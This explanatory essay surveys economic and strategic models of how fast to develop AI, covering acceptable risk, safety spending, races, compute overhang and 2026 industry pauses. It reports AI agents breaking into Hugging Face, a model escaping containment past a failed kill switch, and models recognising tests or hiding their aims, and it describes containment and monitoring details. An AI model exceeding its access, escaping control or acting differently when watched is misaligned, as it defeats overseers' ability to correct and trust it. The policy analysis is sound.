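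In this model, caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case with unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too.

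The 91% figure comes from comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it. Later generations would still live longer if society adopted the same AI twenty years from now, so they would lose very little of this benefit through a delay. If one accepts the model, the figure is evidence against a permanent ban but hardly any evidence against waiting for a safer system.

Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work can no longer reduce the risk. Houlden's *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024) adds pauses for safety work to the model, along with economic growth that doesn't depend on AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code that had hidden some settings under which pausing was best.

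### How much to spend on safety

If safety work can lower the risk, spending on it may replace some of the waiting. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of income people should spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000.

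People should spend less than that if the money removes only part of the risk. In the model, the best share of income s satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is now the one-off risk that remains after the spending, and V is the value of people's future lives measured in years of consumption. The main example has a 1% extinction risk ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of it, and a full year's national output would remove half of that avoidable part.

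If only people now alive count, the best policy in this example is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Including one future group as large as today's population raises the share to 29.5%. If the danger is twenty years away instead of ten, the yearly share falls to 10.2% and the remaining risk is 0.62%, so extra time in this model mostly lets people spend less each year.

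Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, and the results change abruptly with the amount assumed. If spending could remove at most 20% of the risk, the best share of output to spend would be 5.9%, but at 10% it would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different settings, in which the best share averaged 8.1% and was zero in a third of the runs. The model is better evidence that safety research deserves far more money than it is for any particular percentage.

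### Whether growth shortens the danger

Binder's model treats the world's background risk as constant, but *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) lets it change with technology. The paper's central distinction is between state risk and transition risk. State risk comes from living with technology that already exists, such as nuclear arsenals, and lasts as long as the technology does. Transition risk comes from developing something new, as in a one-time experiment that might go wrong.

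If all risk is state risk, the total depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as

total risk = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and Ȧ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time at every level and so halves the total, even though the dangerous levels arrive sooner. (The total here is the sum of the yearly risks, X, and the chance of survival is e^(−X).) Stopping is the worst choice, because any constant risk eventually ends in catastrophe.

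Faster progress helps only if later technology is safe enough, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain why it might be. As people get richer, they value an extra purchase less and their lives more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In the model, the yearly risk therefore rises with technology at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, a name they also use for pollution that rises and then falls as countries get rich. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely in the model only if γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1.

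One simulation starts from a risk of 0.1% a year today and gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

This gain is small compared with what safety work might achieve. Suppose launching superintelligence today carried a 10% risk, and another year of safety work would cut that to 9%. That one-point reduction would be larger than the gain from the entire ten-year leap. The leap would therefore do more harm than good if it took even one such year away from safety researchers.

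Transition risk does not consistently rise or fall with the speed of development. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, the dangerous period is also half as long, so the total risk stays the same. If doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because developers test less carefully when they hurry, the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. They accept that growth can also be too fast if hurrying makes experiments more dangerous.

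Their result applies to technology as a whole. Speeding up AI while everything else stays the same may have the opposite effect. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a rate that does not depend on technology. If technology then advances quickly enough, catastrophe becomes certain, although humanity might have survived slower progress. For AI, the outcome depends heavily on how alignment research advances. Speed would be favoured if the research mainly needs better AI systems to study, and delay if it mainly needs years of human thought.

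A commenter under the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that the argument fails if the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. A high peak alone wouldn't change the result, because a slower society would have to cross the same peak later. But the commenter also suggests spending more on safety without slowing growth. If extra time or money can lower the peak before humanity reaches it, the case for hurrying is much weaker.

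The philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version for a different reason. A summary of his *High risk, low reward* explains that the model linked risk to consumption, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The later model links risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this avoids the problem.

It still assumes that somebody makes good policy, and advanced AI could prevent that. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a world in which AI systems have taken over decisions from people. If the systems' values became fixed before anyone understood that growth was raising the extinction risk, they might underestimate the danger and never take the precautions that a richer human society would have wanted.

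### Waiting to learn, or using AI to learn

The models so far assume that the decision-maker knows how likely a catastrophe is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a society that learns about the risk over time. A new technology raises productivity in many sectors of the economy but may cause serious harm. If it does, some sectors won't be able to return to the old technology.

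In the condition from Acemoglu and Lensman's online appendix, a sector should adopt the technology if today's gain is larger than the expected lasting loss. To find the yearly expected loss, one multiplies four things:

- the probability that the technology is dangerous
- the yearly chance that the harm appears, if it is dangerous
- the chance that the sector can't switch back
- the size of the lasting loss

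Suppose these are 50%, 10%, 50% and ten years of the sector's output. The expected loss is then 25% of a year's output, so a sector that would gain 10% should wait. If years without harm lead people to lower their estimate of the probability of danger to 10%, the expected loss falls to 5%, and the same sector should go ahead. Adoption should therefore start slowly, in sectors that have little to lose, and usually speed up later.

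Acemoglu and Lensman also find that it can be better to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster growth then increases the lasting losses more than it increases the benefits.

Without regulation, companies will adopt AI too fast because other people bear part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector would help but usually isn't enough. Quartz reports that they tentatively favour combining a tax on machine learning with limits on its use in particular sectors.

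Their case for patience is strongest if evidence of harm arrives even while few people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers what happens if people can discover the harm only by using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of effects that are hard to assess in a laboratory. If only use reveals the harm, holding back delays the evidence as well as the benefits, so Gans generally favours faster adoption. If the chance of discovering a problem is proportional to use, cutting use to a tenth lengthens the expected wait for evidence from, say, ten years to a hundred.

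Gans's argument works well for harm that people can repair. If a tutoring program makes students worse at writing, a school can stop using it. When harm is irreversible, slow adoption helps by limiting how many people depend on the technology when the problem appears. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to learn from it. In a related paper, Gans finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance, but a company can't compensate anyone if a catastrophe kills everybody.

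Small-scale use could also fail to reveal the worst dangers, because a misaligned system might hide its aims during use, as Häggström fears it would during tests. Neither waiting for evidence nor gathering it through use would help much unless researchers could inspect the system's aims directly.

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice and Gans's advice can therefore both be right, but for different uses of AI. Rapid adoption makes sense where mistakes are visible and reversible, as in tutoring, while caution makes more sense where a single failure could do permanent harm, as when an AI is given control of weapons or allowed to build its own successor.

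The table compares the models' advice on speed. Jones's spending model isn't in it because it takes AI's arrival date as given.

| Model | Whose welfare counts | What waiting brings | Recommended speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | Everyone who might ever live | Lower existential risk, if the time improves safety | Accept even very long delays that lower the risk |
| Binder, 2021 | Nobody's separately; only humanity's survival | A safer launch, but more years of other risks | Launch when the risk falls to h/(h + λ) |
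| Bostrom, 2026 | People who exist or will exist anyway | A safer launch, but more deaths beforehand | Often wait a few years or less |
| Jones, 2023 | Present and future people, with discounting | Nothing, because the risk doesn't fall | Run the AI until v reaches g/δ, or never start |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Present and future people, with discounting; the authors also track survival | More time exposed to existing dangers | Speed up technology as a whole, unless haste itself adds too much risk |
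| Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024 | Society, including people harmed by others' use | Evidence of harm before many sectors are stuck | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |
| Gans, 2025 | Society, including people harmed by others' use | Little, if only use reveals the harm | Generally adopt faster |

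## Whether slower development would make AI safer

Most models that favour waiting assume that it makes advanced AI safer. Bostrom and Binder include this in their formulas as a rate at which safety work lowers the risk. But researchers might not know what to do with the extra time, or might learn more by releasing systems than by holding them back. Progress might also build up during a pause and arrive all at once, or a less careful developer might catch up.

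### What researchers would do with the time

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, gives the basic case for restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Safety research takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, they will eventually build something that destroys humanity.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, but no leading company stopped.

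Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment was, in his view, like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, work on alignment, study what happens inside models and test them for longer.

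His argument is stronger for alignment experiments than for the letter's other aims. Developers can write audit rules and secure their computers without a model clever enough to deceive anyone. But six months wouldn't have been enough to build good security either. In the 2023 essay *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky warned that this could take years, and companies were still working on it in 2026. Karnofsky wanted the whole world to pause at once, but was less sure that a partial pause was a good idea.

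One could also use Amodei's argument to put off a slowdown every year, because researchers will learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026. He wants to slow down now because he thinks the danger is close. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

Current models may also be easier to study than later ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects the main methods of checking alignment to keep getting less reliable, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he adds that AI might produce many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, and that alignment research probably won't move fast enough for developers to use them all safely. If he is right, the best time to slow down is when models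 are capable enough for studying them to be informative and researchers can still tell what the models are doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt. In their 2025 book they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so end up with systems whose aims nobody chose. Researchers can correct a weak system after it goes wrong, but they could not correct the first system able to take over the world. Alignment methods tested only on weaker systems would therefore have to work on that one the first time. On this view, two years of studying current models might teach researchers a great deal and still leave them unprepared.

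In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Amodei has to assume that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. The disagreement is about how quickly safety work reduces the risk. Two extra years would reduce a 20% risk to 5% if it fell by half each year, but only to about 16% if it fell by a tenth each year.

Anthropic has published a little evidence on this. Its larger recent models show less misaligned behaviour in automated tests than its smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Good scores on today's models also can't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which is about a system that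 doesn't exist yet.

### Learning by release

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI argued that the world would adapt better to AGI if it arrived gradually. A company that releases each system once it is built finds out how people misuse it and where it fails, and can fix those problems before releasing the next one. In an update for a 2025 summit, OpenAI (2025) still listed this practice, which it calls iterative deployment, as part of its framework for its most advanced models.

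The practice clearly helps with faults that users notice and companies can repair. It helped less in 2026, when models from several companies entered outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the worst incident, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Most of these failures happened in testing, before the public could have found them. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had also trained models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the break-in.

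Even so, the incident taught people a good deal. It was one of the two things that convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down. A podcast discussion in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* considers why it alarmed people whom years of talk about extinction had not. Gradual deployment is supposed to teach people through small failures like this one, in which nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But people can learn this way only while the failures are small, and Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults would have done catastrophic damage.

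They also need to hear about incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California is suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general alleges the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

OpenAI's 2023 argument is really for small steps between one system and the next, and slower development could make the steps smaller. A rule that delayed only public release would make them larger, because companies would keep building while the public learned from systems further and further behind those in the laboratories.

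### Progress that builds up during a pause

The same OpenAI essay gave a reason to build AGI early. If developers waited, chips would keep improving, and someone who then built AGI could immediately run it on far more computing power, which would make the takeoff faster. People call this an overhang, and better algorithms can add to it.

An invented example shows how an overhang works. Suppose developers get three times as much computing power each year, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. In a normal year, the best model then uses nine times as much effective computing power as the year before. If governments ban larger training runs for two years while chip production and research continue, the first model after the ban can use 81 times as much as the last one before it. If the ban also stops work on algorithms, the increase is ninefold, the same as in a normal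 year.

Without a ban, developers would have reached the same 81-fold level after two years, but in two steps. The ban keeps them from studying the model in between, though it also means nobody runs that model during those two years. Governments could recover most of the lost experience by limiting the size of each step when the ban ends.

How much progress would build up depends on its source. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were ahead of every other company's models. A ban on very large training runs would therefore not restrict the main source of progress, and the overhang would grow quickly.

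Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog thezvi, notes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so a limit on pretraining alone would have prevented very little of it.

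Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based mostly on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text (lower is better). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete goal, such as a better way to monitor what AI systems are doing. Kaplan's main objection is that a model with a higher loss can be more capable. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, while OpenAI's o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Pachocki had acknowledged that his measure misses advances outside pretraining, and proposed using it along with others.

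Kaplan also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests that a better pause would limit the chips available for research. Researchers find new algorithms by running experiments, so this limit would slow progress in algorithms too. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements show their value only in large training runs. In his made-up example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times as large. Researchers who could run only small experiments might not notice that the technique was useful.

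In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies move computing power from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work, with auditors checking the figures. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something more lasting.

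Yudkowsky and Soares would go further by having governments monitor even small clusters of advanced chips and outlaw the publication of research into more powerful AI techniques. That would deal with most of the overhang, but it is far more intrusive than anything the signatories of the 2023 letter asked for. It may also be hard to do in time. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some strong models, and since June the company has recommended a threshold a tenth as high, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

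backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, worries that international agreements based on watching large data centres may already be out of date, because unmonitored ones could train dangerous systems. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and that the most powerful may have needed more.

### What races do to safety

A company that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

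Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill, and let e be the teams' enmity, meaning how bad a rival's safe win is for a team on a scale where a disaster counts as 1. If the leader chooses safety level s, a rival can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives the rival a chance of about s − Δ of winning safely. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the rival, so overtaking is better when s is greater than Δ/e. When all teams know each other's skill, Δ/e is therefore the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving a rival reason to overtake.

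With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If it is 0.3 or less, the leader can be as careful as it likes. So the race is safer when the lead is larger or when the teams mind less if the other side wins.

More teams usually increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowing how skilled the other teams are, because a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut safety to the minimum. This is a problem for plans that rely on openness. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer idea of where it stands. Checking a rival's safety measures can help, however, because a company that knows others are being careful can be more careful itself.

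Fear of disaster may not slow a race down. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which this fear doesn't deter. If a rival will launch its AI anyway and that AI's failure would kill everyone, a country faces the same danger whether it launches or waits, so the danger doesn't affect its choice, however large it is. This assumes that waiting does nothing to lower the risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team that takes more care does lower the risk, if it can still win.

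*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models two states and allows for the harm from losing control of AI to exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the four possible results: both states pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the state behind it sprints to catch up. The result depends partly on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning. An agreement is very unlikely when a president says that whoever wins with AI wins.

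The researchers are from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter. Their model shows that self-interested states could agree to stop if they saw the downsides in a certain way, but it doesn't establish that the United States and China see them that way.

### The American lead over China

Amodei wants American companies to slow down without letting China overtake them. He backs stronger protection against model theft and restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He also wants to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model.

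The United States has a large advantage in chips. In arguing that the country should keep its lead, Anthropic notes that American companies develop the most capable chips and that export controls limit how many China can get. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that leading American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as their Chinese competitors.

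Chinese models have nevertheless trailed American ones by only about seven months on average. ChinaTalk attributes this small gap to the advantages of following. Chinese companies can distil American models, copy methods that have already worked and buy training data later at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without these advantages.

If that is right, China would slow down somewhat when the United States did. For example, if American companies held each model back for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Restrictions on computing power would shrink the American lead, but ChinaTalk doesn't expect them to eliminate it. However, there is little evidence for the estimate of how much distillation contributes, and distillation would help Chinese companies less as they caught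 up, until they had nobody left to copy.

Theft could end the lead much faster. A thief who copied a finished model would gain months of progress in a day, and a model still in testing is as valuable to steal as one on sale. Stolen algorithms may be nearly as valuable. If Anthropic can train leading models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, someone with its methods would need fewer chips than most people had assumed. A slowdown could therefore help China if security stayed as it is, but if companies used the time to secure their models, it might protect the lead better than racing would.

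China's government responded to Amodei's essay by describing the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to keep an American monopoly on advanced AI and shut China out of governing it, as quoted by the blogger Alberto.

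Amodei's essay asks for China's cooperation and for tighter limits on its chips, with three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information with Beijing about incidents. The New Indian Express points out that in the two-state model, the trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect.

An agreement would also need checking. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

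### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused part of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI defines as "critical". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company used the time to isolate untrusted code more strictly, restrict network access and extend its monitoring to more of what models do with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

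On 20 September, a research model in training bypassed its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. According to a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch had failed.

This is discouraging because the company had spent the first pause strengthening just this kind of barrier. But in August many jobs had yet to move to the safer environments, so the new standards themselves may not have been the problem.

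The second pause seems to have achieved more. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI also built a central system, Control Room, that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Earlier safeguards could depend on each research job's code, which changes often. According to Raj's *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026), Control Room works at the point where the model generates its output, and no job can run if Control Room breaks down.

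Someone must first notice the problem. Under the targets OpenAI set in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to go out, and staff then had another 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. A model could therefore act for most of an hour before the 35 seconds began.

All of these are improvements in containment and monitoring, which engineers can make in weeks. The pauses lasted less than a month in total, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that they improved its models' aims. They are decent evidence that a short stop can fix known faults, but poor evidence about what researchers would achieve in Amodei's year or two. The company's one general lesson, published in September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, was that developers should have to document their safety measures before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it said, they would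 make a full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation, though it admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

The pauses also set OpenAI back. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. In November it said that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow similar standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't join the first pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. Less than a month later, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

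### What embedded evaluators can check

Amodei's answer to the problem of trust is to put outsiders inside the companies. Embedded evaluators would have roughly the access of an employee and could see whether a company trains, tests and protects its models as it says it does. Anthropic committed itself to this in September, and OpenAI named four organisations in November:

- METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
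- Apollo Research studies whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

They can see things like unfinished models, source code and training data. If they have access to the right part of the company, that should be enough to catch it skipping a promised test or training a model during an agreed pause. But they couldn't tell from this whether an honestly run test can detect a model that hides its aims.

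OpenAI's version is also narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports these details, along with OpenAI's response that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

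Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can work without a government behind them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the AI company's employees earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If the industry pays them well, they will depend on it, as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen depended on Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved.

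METR's work at Anthropic supports both sides. METR told the public that AI research had sped up far more than most forecasters expected. This was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares and wanted to look careful. But METR couldn't stop Anthropic from redacting the report.

### Who would set the pace

According to The Indian Express, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September that nothing prevents companies that want to slow down from agreeing not to build superintelligence, and that asking for their preferred regulations first looks like blackmail. He later called Amodei's legislative proposals regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would get rules that serve its own interests. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the leading companies as a cartel.

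No law required OpenAI's pauses, so Sacks is partly right. But the race model explains why a company might stop for 11 days and not for two years. An agreement between competitors might solve that problem, though Amodei fears that antitrust law could forbid it.

The charge of capture is harder to dismiss. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but finds that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. However, McCandlish says that the lower threshold Anthropic recommends would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it trains models more efficiently. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't know how its competitors train their models. A rule can also make AI safer even if it helps the company that proposed it. Karpf would prefer that government make and enforce the rules, which would also slow development if the rules were strict.

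Nadella worries that a few companies would end up in control. He thinks spreading the benefits of AI widely requires open models as well as closed ones. Slower development would still let the benefits spread, because hospitals and schools could spend years putting existing systems to use. But slower development is harder to reconcile with publishing the most capable models, because anyone can copy and modify a published model, and the developer can't withdraw it if evaluators later find a dangerous fault.

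## Whether a nearer date makes safety research more urgent

Unless a slowdown gives them more time, safety researchers have only until advanced AI arrives to do their work. An earlier date seems to make that work more urgent, except for projects that take so long that nobody could finish them by then.

### Mars and the asteroid

In early 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the dangers of superintelligent machines. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might settle Mars in a few hundred years, and some might then die of overcrowding, but nobody could usefully work on that now. In the interview, published in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. He worried more about jobs.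 He made the Mars comparison again a year later, according to Higginbotham's *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016). In October 2023 he still thought people were vastly exaggerating the threat to humanity's existence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

The best-known reply came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argued that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't say in advance how much time they needed. Russell also thought Ng had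 chosen the wrong comparison, since nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but many people were trying to build more capable AI. He compared their work to planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there.

Russell's reply answers Ng's point about distance, but it answers less well his other remark about evil AI, "I don't know how to productively work on that". Engineers could start on the asteroid because they would know its orbit and the physics of pushing it. In 2015 nobody could run experiments on a large language model, because the design behind today's models did not appear until 2017. People could have trained researchers who would later switch to language models, so Ng was wrong if he meant that no preparation was possible. He had a better case against detailed technical work on systems that nobody could yet describe.

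His guess about how far away AGI is looks less plausible now. Even the expert panel that put AGI at 2050, one of the more cautious groups in the present dispute, places it decades away rather than centuries.

### When a project becomes urgent

Under Russell's rule, if a project takes L years and advanced AI will arrive in T years, the project must start within T − L years. It becomes urgent as T falls toward L, and once T is less than L, it would finish too late to be useful. Suppose it is the end of 2026. A five-year project can wait until 2030 if AI will arrive in 2035, but it has to start in 2027 if AI will arrive in 2032. If AI will arrive in 2029, it is already too late to start, and the people who would have done the project should do something else.

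In practice, nobody knows when AI will arrive. Delaying a project by a year does harm only if AI arrives after the project would have finished on the original schedule but before it finishes on the new one. The expected loss is the project's benefit multiplied by the probability that AI arrives between those two dates.

Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts, a safety research project due to finish in January 2029 had a 72% chance of finishing before such AI arrived. A four-year delay would have cut that to 37%. For a project due in January 2033, the same delay would have cut the chance from 37% to 24%. The quick project loses 35 percentage points and the slow one 13, so if AI is likely to arrive soon, delay hurts quick projects most.

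L can change too. If AI systems could do much of the safety research, work that takes people years might take months. AI companies have said they will rely on this, using their AI systems for alignment and security work once those systems are speeding up AI research. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra recorded in October 2025, noted that no company had committed to spending a particular share of its AI labour on this work, and that competitive pressure at that point might be too strong to resist. Anyone who puts off safety work because AI will later do it faster is relying on companies to keep a vague promise when keeping it is hardest.

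### Why an early date might offer more leverage

People also have to choose which possible date to prepare for, and the choice depends partly on leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if advanced AI arrives on that date. Urgent work can have little leverage for an extra person, as it would if every government were already working on the asteroid and one more volunteer joined.

Many people who worry about AI takeover think they have the most leverage if advanced AI arrives soon. Philosopher William MacAskill and researcher Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of different years.

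| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current leading American company | Probably the United States, perhaps with a different company or a government project | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Takeoff | Fast, driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Surrounding world | Much like today's, with little use of AI outside software | Nearly a decade of experience with AI at today's level or better | AI long since part of the economy |

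There are two main arguments for concentrating on the possibility that AI arrives in 2027. First, the problem is more neglected if AI arrives soon, because governments and charities won't have had time to take it up, so each person who works on it makes more difference. Second, the risk of takeover is probably higher, so there is more risk to reduce. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted systems to watch it, and these plans work less well when capabilities rise quickly. MacAskill and Taylor add that people who care about safety have unusual influence now, since many of them work at or with the leading companies. They would lose much of that influence if a government took over AI development or if China took the lead.

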